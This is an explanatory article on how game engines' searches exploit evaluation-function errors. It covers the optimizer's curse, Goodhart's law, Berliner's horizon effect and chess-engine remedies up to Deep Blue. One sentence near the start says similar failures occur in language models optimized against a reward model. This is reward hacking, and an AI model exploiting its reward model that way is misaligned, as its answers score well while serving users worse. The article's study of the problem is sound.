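# How search exploits errors in the evaluation functions of game engines

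## How an engine chooses moves, and why the best estimate is often an overestimate

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. To choose a move, it tries out sequences of legal moves from the current position and scores the position where each sequence ends. The scores come from an evaluation function, a rule or neural network that estimates how good a position is before the game is over. The engine then plays the move that guarantees the best score, whatever the opponent plays.

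Because the scores are estimates, some are too high. An engine that compares millions of positions and picks the one with the highest score will sometimes pick a good position and sometimes one that the evaluation function overrates, and it can't distinguish the two by comparing scores. The game is still won or lost under the rules, however high the estimate was. Chess programmers described clear cases of this problem in the 1970s. Related failures have since turned up in Go engines built on neural networks, and in language models that developers optimize against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer.

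### The game tree and the exact result

All the ways a game can continue form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and every path ends where the rules assign an exact result of a win, a loss or a draw.

Unfinished positions have an exact result too, if both sides play perfectly. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains that, because both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, every chess position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Two players of unlimited intellect would know the result from the starting position and would not need to play the game.

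A few games have a shortcut to the exact result. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, the shortcut is to write the pile sizes in binary, one above the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is in a losing position. A Nim machine needs to look only one move ahead, and its evaluation has no errors for search to exploit.

Chess has no known shortcut, so the only option is to work backward from the ends of the tree. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10¹²⁰. Computers are much faster now than in 1950, but still far too slow. Stockfish 18, a free chess engine stronger than any human, searches more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Even if each position completed a whole game, the full calculation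 would take over 10¹⁰³ years.

Shannon's alternative, a dictionary with the right move for every position, would also be too large. Tromp, in *John's Chess Playground*, estimates that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal Go positions on the standard 19×19 board, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰.

### Scoring an unfinished position

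So the engine has to stop early and estimate. A position where the search stops is called a leaf. Shannon's example of an evaluation function first counts material: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts Black's total from White's. It also takes off half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king is worth 200 points, so that losing it outweighs everything else.

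Shannon acknowledged that the chess principles behind the formula have "only a kind of statistical validity" and that probably all of them fail in particular positions. It was clear from the start that the formula can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White captures Black's queen and Black will recapture on the next move. If the search stops between the two captures, the formula puts White nine points ahead in a position that is about level. Errors like this, where the search stops just before something important happens, cause the horizon effect.

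Programmers wrote and tuned such formulas by hand for decades. Stockfish removed the last of its handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, and now relies on a neural network. A network's scores are much more accurate than Shannon's, but they are still estimates.

### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

In a procedure called minimax, the engine works back from the scores at the leaves to the root. At each position, it takes the highest score among the available moves if it is the engine's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. Engine programmers measure the depth of the search in plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

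Shannon drew a tree two plies deep, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The values of White's moves are +1, −7 and −6. The leaf scores below are invented to give the same values.

| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | +3 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +9 | 0 | −6 |

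Black picks the lowest score in each row, and White picks the row whose lowest score is highest, which is A. The +9 in the bottom row doesn't affect White's choice, because Black would never choose it.

An engine can reach the same choice with less work. Once it has finished row A, White is sure of at least +1. In row B the second reply gives −7, so B cannot be worth more than −7 and the engine can skip the third reply. In row C the first reply is enough to show that C cannot beat A. The engine has scored six of the nine leaves and still plays A. This method, called alpha-beta, never changes the value that minimax assigns to the root.

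Alpha-beta's saving depends on the order in which the engine tries moves. With b moves in every position and a search n plies deep, minimax scores bⁿ leaves. If the engine always tries the best move first and n is even, alpha-beta scores only 2b^(n/2) − 1, a result that the Chess Programming Wiki traces to Michael Levin in 1961. In chess, with about 35 moves per position, an eight-ply search scores 2.25 trillion leaves in the worst case and 3 million in the best. Real programs come fairly close to the best case. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) reports tests of tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions away from the leaves where a program could stop searching early, it could do so after the first move it tried more than 90% of the time.

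Alpha-beta therefore lets the engine search deeper, but it doesn't correct wrong scores. Suppose the leaf at −7 in row B really is that bad for White, but the evaluation function gives it +5 because the search stopped in the middle of an exchange. The lowest score in row B is then +2, so an error in one of the nine leaves makes the engine play B instead of A. If the function had erred the other way and scored the leaf at −12, the engine would still have played A. Underrating can also do harm, when it makes the engine pass over the best move. But the move the engine plays is more likely than the others to have been overrated.

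### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an engine has 30 legal moves, all truly worth 0, and estimates each with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the 30 is 2.04 on average. A single estimate has about an 84% chance of being below +1, but the chance that all 30 are below +1 is only about 0.5%. The chance that at least one exceeds +2 is about 50%.

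*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. It discusses business decisions, where an executive who picks the project with the best forecast is disappointed on average. In its figures, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces, the overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten, growing quickly at first and then more slowly.

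The proof does not assume that the errors are normally distributed or independent. The "pick" is the option with the highest estimate, and the "best" is the option with the highest true value.

1. The pick's true value is no higher than the best's. So the pick's estimate exceeds the pick's own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best's true value.
2. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best's estimate. So the gap in step 1 is at least the error in the best's own estimate.
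3. That last error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. The pick's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

Choosing the move with the highest estimate is still useful. If the true values of the 30 moves also vary, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error of equal spread. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest averages 2.04 × √2, or 2.89. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from the true values, so on average half of any high estimate is real. The chosen move is therefore worth 1.44 on average, compared with 0 for a move picked at random.

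A perfect judge would have found a move worth 2.04, and a random choice would have averaged 0. The engine's errors made its choice 0.60 worse than the perfect judge's, but it still did 1.44 better than chance, even though the score it reported was twice as high as it should have been. Gelman makes the same point about decisions in general in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The estimate of what the choice will bring is too optimistic, but the choice itself may be the best one available.

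In this model, having more candidate moves improves play, even though it increases both the overestimate and the gap in true value between the chosen move and the best one. With 1,000 moves instead of 30, the top estimate rises to 4.58 and the true value of the chosen move rises to 2.29. If engines made only errors as well-behaved as the model's, the curse would inflate the displayed evaluation but do little harm to play.

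### When the inflation is large, and when it matters

The same effect had appeared earlier in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) studied Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action partly from the highest estimate at the next step. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.94ε for 30 actions. Q-learning then uses this inflated value in the next estimate. In a simulated robot task, one of their less successful learners often produced values 10 or more above the target, although no reward was larger than 1.

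Thrun and Schwartz expected much less trouble in games, "since often the number of good moves is small". If one move stands far above the rest, errors rarely change the choice, and the estimate of a move that wins on merit is fair. Smith and Winkler's numbers let one check how far above it has to stand. They took three options with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. Their original table understated the inflation because of a mistake in the simulation, and these are the figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

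| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the uncorrected table had 0.22, less than half the correct figure. So the reassurance about games holds when the best move leads by two or three times the typical error, as a forced recapture might, but it is weaker for a quiet position with a dozen reasonable moves. A larger overestimate also doesn't always do more harm. The overestimate is largest when there is no gap, but it does no harm there because every option is equally good. At a gap of 1 the overestimate is smaller, but the engine picks a worse option 27% of the time.

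Errors that all the options share do not affect the choice between them. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the better-looking estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the two errors always agree, it is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. The leaves of one search have a lot in common because the same function scores them and most of the pieces often stand on the same squares. If that function overrates White's pawns by the same amount in every line, the error cancels when the engine compares moves, but an error that appears in only some lines does not cancel.

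A standard remedy, which Smith and Winkler recommend, is to shrink each estimate toward its prior expectation before comparing the options, and to shrink unreliable estimates more. If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior expectation, this corrects the reported value without changing the ranking. It can change the decision when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by the blogger lukeprog, made up an example with ten boxes of coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label was 60. Someone who trusted the labels would take that box and get 45 coins instead of 50.

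Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. An engine would need an estimate of how far off its evaluation of each position is likely to be, but a plain evaluation function returns only a single number.

The calculation for a single maximum also leaves out the opponent's turns, where minimax takes the lowest score and so favours underestimates. It is harder to work out what happens to errors as they pass up through many alternating moves, a question theorists studied from 1979 onward.

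### Goodhart's law

In the examples so far, a higher estimate has meant a better move on average, however high the estimate. This can fail when the errors are distributed differently. Suppose the engine scores 99 moves in 100 exactly right, with true values spread as before. The remaining one in 100 is a losing sacrifice worth −5 that the evaluation function scores at +5. Whenever such a move is among the candidates, the engine will almost certainly play it. With 10 candidates, this happens about 10% of the time, and the chosen move is worth 0.91 on average. With 30 candidates, the average falls to 0.21. With 100, it is −2.25, far worse than picking a move at random.

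All three cases use the same evaluation function, which is more accurate on a typical move than the noisy one that did well with 1,000 candidates. The cases differ in how hard the engine searches for a high score. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure once they use it as a target.

The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law overlap but make different claims. The curse is a theorem about unbiased estimates, and it can hold even while choices steadily improve. Goodhart's law is a looser, empirical claim that optimizing a measure weakens or breaks its link to the goal. For a game engine, the practical question is whether its evaluation function makes many small errors that roughly average out or a few large ones that a wider search is more likely to reach.

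### Who steers the game into the error

An engine can reach a misjudged position in two ways. One is a self-inflicted error, in which its search compares many lines and settles on one that the evaluation function overrates. The opponent need not know anything about the misjudgment. David Eppstein of UC Irvine, in *Which nodes to search?* (1997), describes a chess program that is bound to lose a trapped knight within its seven-ply search. By giving up a pawn elsewhere, it can delay the loss until just after the search stops, so the line appears to lose only a pawn. The program repeats this on later moves and ends up losing several pawns and the knight.

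In the other case, the error is opponent-induced, meaning that the opponent steers the game toward a position the engine misjudges. Eppstein adds that the flaw "used to be an easy way to win games against computers", so players who knew about it could set up the trapped piece on purpose. The evaluation function may be wrong about the same positions in both cases, but self-inflicted errors show up in ordinary games, where the opponent is only trying to play well. An opponent-induced error can depend on positions so unusual that ordinary play almost never reaches them, and the engine's record against normal opponents then gives little warning.

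Minimax only partly protects an engine against a deliberate opponent, although it assumes one at every second ply. The simulated opponent picks replies that lower the engine's own evaluation, so it shares all of that evaluation's mistakes. A real opponent with better judgment can steer toward a position that the engine evaluates as comfortable but that is actually lost for the engine.

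## The horizon effect as Berliner described it, 1973–1974

A program that throws away pawns to delay losing a trapped knight is showing the horizon effect. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, named the effect while working on a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He described it in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) and argued that the chess programs of the day had a basic design fault. He expanded the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), and gave a worked position for almost every point.

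The programs Berliner had in mind were not strong. In the late 1960s Richard Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, earned a Class C rating in tournaments against people, just below the median for tournament players. By 1974 no program had held a stable rating above that class. The best ones searched about five plies ahead without examining every legal move. Richard Cichelli described them in a working paper that appeared alongside the tournament announcement *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (ACM, 1973). Greenblatt's program and Chess 3.6, the leading program from Northwestern University, used hand-written chess rules to discard unpromising moves, which kept their search trees below 20,000 leaves.

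### What the evaluation cannot detect

Berliner begins with the simplest case, a search that stops in the middle of an exchange. A program that counts pieces after one ply will take a rook with its queen, even if the opponent can then take the queen.

Berliner wrote that for a program of this kind, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". A danger that is obvious halfway down a line affects the choice of move only if it also shows up in the score at the end of that line.

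Programmers already had a partial fix for the queen blunder, called quiescence search, which plays out the captures at each leaf before scoring it. Berliner agreed that a program needs something like it, but he pointed out that it splits the search into two parts with different rules. Up to the depth limit the program considers moves of every kind, and beyond the limit it considers only captures. Some threats depend on a quiet move, such as a pawn push that traps a piece. If the program can fit in enough other moves first, the quiet move falls beyond the limit, where the program doesn't consider it, and the threat no longer affects the score. Minimax then selects the line with the extra moves because it scores higher than the line in which the threat is visible.

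### The trapped bishop

Berliner's main example needs a search of only three plies. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells it in modern algebraic notation. A black pawn on b5 attacks a white bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then attacks it again by pushing another pawn from c5 to c4, and the bishop has no safe square left. A human player sees at once that White will lose the bishop.

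The program first tries retreating the bishop to b3. Black pushes the pawn to c4, and White makes some third move. The full search ends there, and the captures-only search finds that the pawn takes the bishop. So far the program is right, and it looks for a better move.

The program then tries pushing a pawn to e5, where it attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight in return, so Black's best reply is to capture the pawn on e5. White uses the third ply to retreat the bishop to b3, and the full search ends. Black can still win the bishop by pushing a pawn to c4, but the program never considers that move because it isn't a capture. No capture wins the bishop, so the program scores the line as the loss of one pawn and plays the pawn to e5.

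Black takes the pawn. The program now searches three plies from the new position and sees the push to c4 again. The bishop is still in trouble, and White is a pawn down. The program then finds that its rook can take a black bishop on d7. A knight recaptures, the white bishop retreats to b3, and the full search again ends just before the push to c4. The line therefore appears to lose only a rook for a bishop, which is a smaller loss than a bishop for nothing.

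By Shannon's piece values, White would have lost 3 points at first. The two attempts to save the bishop raise the loss to 6: one for the pawn, two for exchanging a rook for a bishop, and three for the original bishop, which Black still wins. Berliner reported that he had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. He did not name the programs or games. The bishop position is a teaching example, with the depth set at three plies for simplicity, but he said similar examples are fairly easy to construct for any depth.

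Here the program accepts losses to create the error, whereas the independent random errors behind the optimizer's curse would exist whatever the program did. Every line that ends with the bishop on b3 and the black pawn still on c5 gets the same overestimate, worth about a bishop. The program looks for the line that reaches such a position with the smallest loss, and it will accept any loss up to the value of the bishop. A position that offers more ways to delay is therefore more dangerous, since it is more likely that one of them will keep the loss within that limit.

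In an article first published in German in 1983, Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, documented a case involving the CC Sensory 9, a popular commercial chess computer. The computer had a knight stuck in the corner, which White's king could take immediately, but it also had pawns that would win the game once its king came to support them. Taking the knight loses for White. Friedel moved his king one square away instead, a move he called nonsensical against a human. This put the loss of the knight close enough to the computer's search horizon for a sacrifice to hide it. When the computer analysed the winning king move, it found that it would now lose the knight, so it gave up a pawn to push that loss beyond the horizon. Two moves later it gave up another pawn for the same reason, and the game was a draw. Friedel explained that if the white king had stayed beside the knight,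 the computer would have found that it could not save the knight and would have won easily.

### Sightings before the effect had a name

Berliner called this the negative horizon effect and did not claim to have discovered it. He listed four earlier reports of it: Christopher Strachey's in 1952, Greenblatt's in 1967, his own in 1970, and one by Larry Atkin and colleagues at Northwestern in 1971.

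Strachey, a schoolteacher, had written a program for draughts (checkers) on the Ferranti Mark I computer in Manchester. David Link, who reconstructed the program, described its behaviour in 2012 in Resurrection, the journal of the Computer Conservation Society. The program usually looked three moves ahead and scored the result by counting three points for a king and one for an ordinary piece. When its opponent was about to get a king, it sacrificed all its pieces. A new king for the opponent lowered the program's score by two points, while a sacrificed piece lowered it by only one, and because captures are compulsory in draughts, each sacrifice forced the opponent to delay making the king. To remedy this, Strachey let the search continue past its normal depth if one of the last two moves had been a capture.

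The horizon effect had at least one other name before 1973. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Horizon Effect* page quotes Gary Boos, who worked on the program Mr. Turk, telling a 1971 panel that fixed-depth searches suffered from an "Ostrich Effect". He said that even Northwestern's Chess 3.0 had it.

### Gains taken too early

In the negative horizon effect, a program delays a loss until it falls beyond the search depth, where the program cannot see it. Berliner thought that earlier writers had largely overlooked a second form, the positive horizon effect, in which the program takes a gain that it cannot keep or that would be worth more if it waited.

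Berliner's first example uses a five-ply search. White would like a knight on e5, a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a single move. If White plays the knight there at once, the search includes Black's reply and the knight earns no bonus. So the program chooses a line that first exchanges a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks. Those exchanges take four plies, the knight lands on e5 on the fifth, and the search stops before Black can answer, so the score includes the full bonus for a well-placed knight. On the next move the program finds that the knight can't stay on e5, but it has already made the pawn exchange, which it had no other reason to make and can't undo.

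The order of moves also matters in the second example, where the search is three plies deep and the evaluation function rewards a rook for controlling an open file (a column with no pawns on it). White can open a file at any time, and Black can't prevent it. The right plan is to put a rook on the file first and open it later. If White does that, Black has time to bring a rook to the same file, and the search ends with the two sides contesting it. If White opens the file first, Black must recapture, White's rook arrives on the third ply, and the search ends with White in sole control. The program therefore chooses this order. Black then brings a rook to the file, and White loses most of the advantage.

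In the third example, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn forces Black to give up a knight for it. White then has more material but must checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. White could instead make two bishop moves that Black cannot stop, after which the pawn would become a queen without Black being able to trade the knight for it. The program pushes the pawn immediately because a gain beyond the third ply adds nothing to the score. Berliner wanted programs to treat a pawn like this as "money in the bank" and compare the ways of using it before choosing one.

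Only the knight example and the file example involve an evaluation that is too high. In the pawn example, the program does win material and its score for the line may be fair, but it undervalues waiting. Berliner accepted that the tree search is usually not at fault in such cases. The program lacks the knowledge that a gain it has found might be available later in a better form.

### Greenblatt's two-ply check

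Greenblatt had introduced a safeguard in 1967, and the Northwestern group used it too. Whenever the search found a new best line, the program extended that line by two more plies to check whether the reason for preferring it still held.

This check works in the trapped-bishop position. After the pawn sacrifice and the retreat to b3, the two additional plies let Black push the pawn to c4, and the search shows that the bishop is still lost, so the program keeps its pawn and its rook. The check also takes little computation, because it applies only to lines the program is about to choose.

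Berliner called the two-ply test a stopgap because it can reveal whether a one-move threat is still there but can't deal properly with threats that take two moves or more. He suggested that few programmers had noticed this limitation because their programs played at a level where two-move threats were rare and other mistakes lost more games. A test that looked adequate in Class C chess would fail more often against better opponents.

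Berliner also claimed more broadly that shifting the horizon can't deal with the effect adequately. Each delaying move and its reply take up two plies, so one more delaying move is enough to hide the same loss from a program that searches two plies deeper. The computer scientist Tony Marsland gave an example in a 1992 encyclopedia article, which the Chess Programming Wiki reproduces. A white bishop in the corner attacks the black queen along a diagonal, and the queen can't leave the diagonal because the black king is behind it. Black can block the diagonal with four pawns, one after another, but the bishop takes each of them. An eight-ply search can therefore end with the queen still on the board, and a program that then examines only captures may score the position as though giving up four pawns had saved the queen.

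A deeper search helps once the delays run out. If the same program searched ten plies and had only three pawns with which to delay the loss, it would find that the queen falls. Berliner's argument is strongest where delays are plentiful, as they often are in a middlegame full of possible captures and checks. He also thought that searching deeper would take a prohibitive amount of computing time, which he estimated grew by a factor of about 20 with every two additional plies.

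### Berliner's remedies

Berliner traced the problem to terms in the evaluation function that the program scores too early. He called a term premature if one side can force a noticeable change in its value without a compensating change in some other term. Material is premature in the middle of an exchange, and a bonus for a centrally placed knight is premature if the opponent can chase the knight away. Programs in 1974 checked only whether material was premature, and usually only by trying captures, so they missed forks and threats of checkmate. Berliner wanted them to check every term. For example, if the function penalizes a bishop for being stuck behind its own pawns, the program should try to find out whether the bishop is permanently stuck.

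For the negative effect, he proposed two more specific remedies:

- The program could use the same rules for choosing moves before and after the depth limit. The pawn push to c4 would then be open to consideration wherever it occurred, and delaying it would gain nothing. He chose this approach for his own program.
- The program could keep a description of each bad consequence it had found, such as "the pawn push to c4 traps the bishop on b3", and test for it again at later leaves.

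Handling the positive horizon effect also required chess knowledge. After detecting a gain, the program would need a way to judge, not necessarily by tree search, whether it could gain more by waiting.

In Berliner's approach, the program would decide at each position whether to stop, depending on how settled the position was, instead of searching to a fixed depth. For such a search to end without an imposed limit, he wrote, the sum of i × P(i) over all values of i has to be less than 1, where P(i) is the probability that the program tries i moves at a position. This means that the average position must lead to fewer than one further position. He conceded that a real program would still need some maximum depth or time and would still make errors, but he expected these to be ordinary errors of judgement, orders of magnitude smaller than those caused by the horizon effect.

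More careful analysis at each position leaves time for fewer positions. Berliner estimated that his approach needed at least ten times as much processing per position, which on the computers of the time meant trees of at most 5,000 positions. To reach 14 plies within that limit, a program could try fewer than two moves at each position on average, so it would have to be very good at recognizing which moves mattered.

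Berliner wrote a program called CAPS-II to test these ideas. It dealt only with tactics, meaning sequences of forcing moves that win or lose material. It tried between 1.5 and 3 moves per position and regularly searched to 10 plies, twice the depth of the leading programs. When a line went badly, a component called the Causality Facility checked whether the latest move was the cause and, if it wasn't, looked for moves that dealt with the actual cause. CAPS-II did well on tactical problems written for human players and solved some with long solutions, but it failed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved. It did not play a good complete game. Berliner attributed this to missing tactical routines and a lack of positional knowledge. The results support his claim that a selective program could search deeper, but they are weak evidence that his remedies would make a program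 stronger overall.

### The forecast

Berliner concluded in 1973 that the structure of the most successful programs "cannot be extended to play Master level chess". He also wrote in his thesis that programs whose computation grows exponentially with depth "will never attain the Master level of play".

Besides the horizon effect, Berliner argued that a master has to calculate a long way ahead. One of his positions contains a forced checkmate 19 plies deep that begins with a queen sacrifice. A former world champion had found it while playing 20 games at once, and Berliner believed that almost every master would solve it. In his experience, a player needed to see 14 plies or more at least once a game. Every two extra plies multiplied the computing required by 20, so going from 5 plies to 14 would take roughly 700,000 times as much. Results supported his argument. Programs had barely improved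 between 1968 and 1973, and in recent computer tournaments, programs that examined selected moves with some care had done better than programs that examined every move and evaluated little.

The forecast was wrong, as faster computers and better-directed search later showed. It relied on an estimate of how much computation deep search would need and on a judgement that no program could manage that much. The diagnosis of the horizon effect relies on neither, because it applies wherever a search stops and an imperfect function scores the position reached. Marsland, writing almost two decades after the thesis, still called the effect an unresolved defect and said that all chess programs exhibited it.

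## Quiescence search, extensions and deeper search in chess, 1974–2026

After 1974 the strongest chess programs kept the design that Berliner had dismissed. They searched legal moves to a set depth with alpha-beta, and their programmers relied on faster machines to increase that depth. To reduce the horizon effect, programmers improved the capture search at the leaves and had programs search forcing lines more deeply than others.

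### Quiescence search

The idea of scoring only settled positions is as old as computer chess. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, traces it to Shannon, who wanted to score only "relatively quiescent" positions, and to Alan Turing, who called such positions "dead".

Mediocre Chess' *Quiescent search and the horizon effect*, a guide by the programmer of a small engine, gives a simple example. White attacks a pawn on a2 with two rooks, and Black defends it with two rooks. Suppose White takes the pawn and both sides keep recapturing. A program that stops at a fixed depth and counts material gets these results:

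| Search depth | Last capture searched | White's gain or loss | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | White takes the pawn | +1 | Take the pawn |
| 2 plies | Black takes a rook | −4 | Leave it |
| 3 plies | White takes a rook | +1 | Take the pawn |
| 4 plies | Black takes the other rook | −4 | Leave it |

White should leave the pawn alone, but the program finds this only at even depths. A quiescence search gives the right answer at any depth. When the ordinary search reaches its limit, the program does the following:

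1. It scores the position as it stands. The side to move can accept this score and stop capturing, an option that programmers call standing pat.
2. If the score is already so good for that side that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program returns it and searches no further.
3. Otherwise the program tries each capture and repeats the procedure from the opponent's side.
4. It returns the best result for the side to move, counting the option to stop.

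In the example, a one-ply search reaches the position after White takes the pawn. Black can decline to capture, which leaves White a point ahead, or take the rook, which leaves White at −4. White can then accept that score or recapture, but recapturing lets Black take the second rook, which also leaves White at −4. Black therefore takes the first rook, and the program scores taking the pawn at −4 for White.

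The search needs the option to stop because captures in chess are voluntary. Suppose a player's only capture is to take a defended pawn with the queen. If the search forced that capture, it would score the position eight points too low.

But standing pat assumes that the side to move has some quiet move that keeps the score at least as good. When the opponent attacks two pieces at once, the player to move may be able to save only one of them, yet the static score still counts both. Marsland complained in 1986 that quiescence searches handled such forks and threats of checkmate badly, and that no theory existed for choosing which moves to include. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a partial remedy. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu explain in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it could search one ply further when the side to move had more than one piece hanging, meaning the opponent could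 apparently take each safely.

A quiescence search usually takes a small share of computing time, because captures run out. It can still grow out of control if the program tries poor captures first, so Mediocre starts with captures of the most valuable piece, using the least valuable attacker first. According to the guide, an engine with only one ply of ordinary search can play decent chess once it has a quiescence search. Such an engine would still miss the quiet pawn push that trapped Berliner's bishop.

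### Extending the forcing lines

The Chess Programming Wiki lists check extensions among the techniques designed to reduce horizon effects. In a typical version, the engine searches one ply deeper whenever a move gives check. A check and its reply then use one ply of the remaining depth instead of two, so hiding the same loss takes about twice as many checks.

The extra ply adds fairly little computation because a player in check usually has few legal replies. Adding two plies would cancel the delay completely, but a long series of checks could keep the search going almost without end. Campbell and colleagues found that a full two-ply extension for every forcing move and forced reply almost always led to such a near-endless search.

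Many delaying moves are not checks. For example, a player can sacrifice a piece that the opponent has to recapture. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced a more general method, the singular extension, in their program ChipTest. A move is singular if it is much better than every alternative. To test for this, the engine searches the alternatives to a reduced depth and checks whether any comes within a set margin of the best move. If none does, it searches the best move more deeply.

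The test needs no chess knowledge, and it can pick out a necessary recapture as well as the only defence to a threat. ChipTest won the 1987 North American computer championship. Anantharaman and colleagues argued that the extensions had mattered more than its speed, which many people credited for the win, and reported that the extensions added little computation to the search. Stockfish introduced a restricted form in version 1.6, in 2009, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* page.

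Deep Blue took the approach much further. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine. The designers therefore made the search go deeper on forcing lines. Each forced reply gives a side up to two plies of credit, depending on how forcing the exchange is. Once a side has more than two plies of credit, the search converts the excess into extra depth, rounded up to a whole number of plies, so a credit of 2.5 adds one ply and a credit of 3.25 adds two. A single forced reply usually doesn't extend the search, but a long run of them extends it far enough that the delaying moves are more likely to run out.

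These methods reduced Deep Blue's ordinary search depth by about two plies. In three minutes it searched all moves to an average of 12.2 plies, and it searched the most forcing lines much deeper. In tests on two positions from the 1997 match, a smaller version of the machine reached an estimated 30 to 40 plies during a nominal 12-ply search.

Deep Blue searched positions near the root in software, then used custom chips to search the last four or five plies under simpler rules before starting the quiescence search. Campbell and colleagues acknowledged that the switch from software to hardware search could itself cause horizon effects. Berliner had found such effects in programs that switched from searching all moves to searching only captures.

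### Shortcuts and their blind spots

Engines search some lines more deeply by skipping work on others. In null-move pruning, the engine lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the opponent's replies less deeply than usual, often by two or three plies. If the side that passed still scores so high that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine assumes that a real move would do at least as well and stops searching there.

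This assumption fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing because every legal move does harm. In one standard example, White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, while Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king defends its own pawn and attacks the opponent's, so the player who has to move loses a pawn and then the game. If White could pass on its turn, Black would have to move and White would win, so null-move pruning can treat a lost position as a won one.

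Engines usually avoid this problem by skipping the null move when a player has only a king and pawns. Zugzwang can also occur with more pieces, so some engines confirm the result with a shallower search of real moves. Deep Blue's designers left out null-move pruning because they thought the early evidence for it was too weak. They used the pass to detect threats instead. If a side loses quickly after passing, the opponent has a threat, and the search can give the line credit towards an extension.

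Marsland describes a similar weakness in razoring, which drops unpromising lines near the leaves. Razoring relies on the side to move being able to improve its score, so it can fail in zugzwang or when two pieces are under attack.

Late move reductions rely on the order in which the engine tries moves. The engine searches the first few moves at a position to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If a later move scores unexpectedly well, the engine searches it again at full depth. With good ordering, the best move usually comes early, so the engine saves a great deal of time and loses little accuracy.

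The engine can miss a quiet move whose benefit appears only near the end of the line. If the benefit takes 15 plies to appear and the engine searches the move to only 12, the move looks pointless and the engine does not search it again. The engine then either passes over a good move of its own or misses the opponent's best reply. In the second case, it overrates its own move and becomes more likely to play it. A deeper search would eventually find the reply, but until then there is a horizon effect on that one branch.

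### Berliner's forecast against the record

In 1983 Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, proved Berliner's forecast wrong by earning a US Master rating with a search that grew exponentially with depth, running on special-purpose hardware. Marsland (1991) records in *Computer Chess and Search* that this won Thompson and Condon $5,000 from a prize fund that Berliner administered.

Belle had already tied for first place at the 1980 world computer championship with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland considered this result perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge. The programmers of Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, had also begun with a selective program. They found that the time saved by selecting moves was often not worth the risk of discarding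 a good one, and they gave up selection once they had a faster computer.

Experts found the pace of progress hard to predict. On a 1984 panel, one member expected a computer to be unrivalled at chess within five years, two said around the end of the century, and Thompson said only that it was inevitable. Marsland, the most pessimistic, said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988. Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in 1997. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster.

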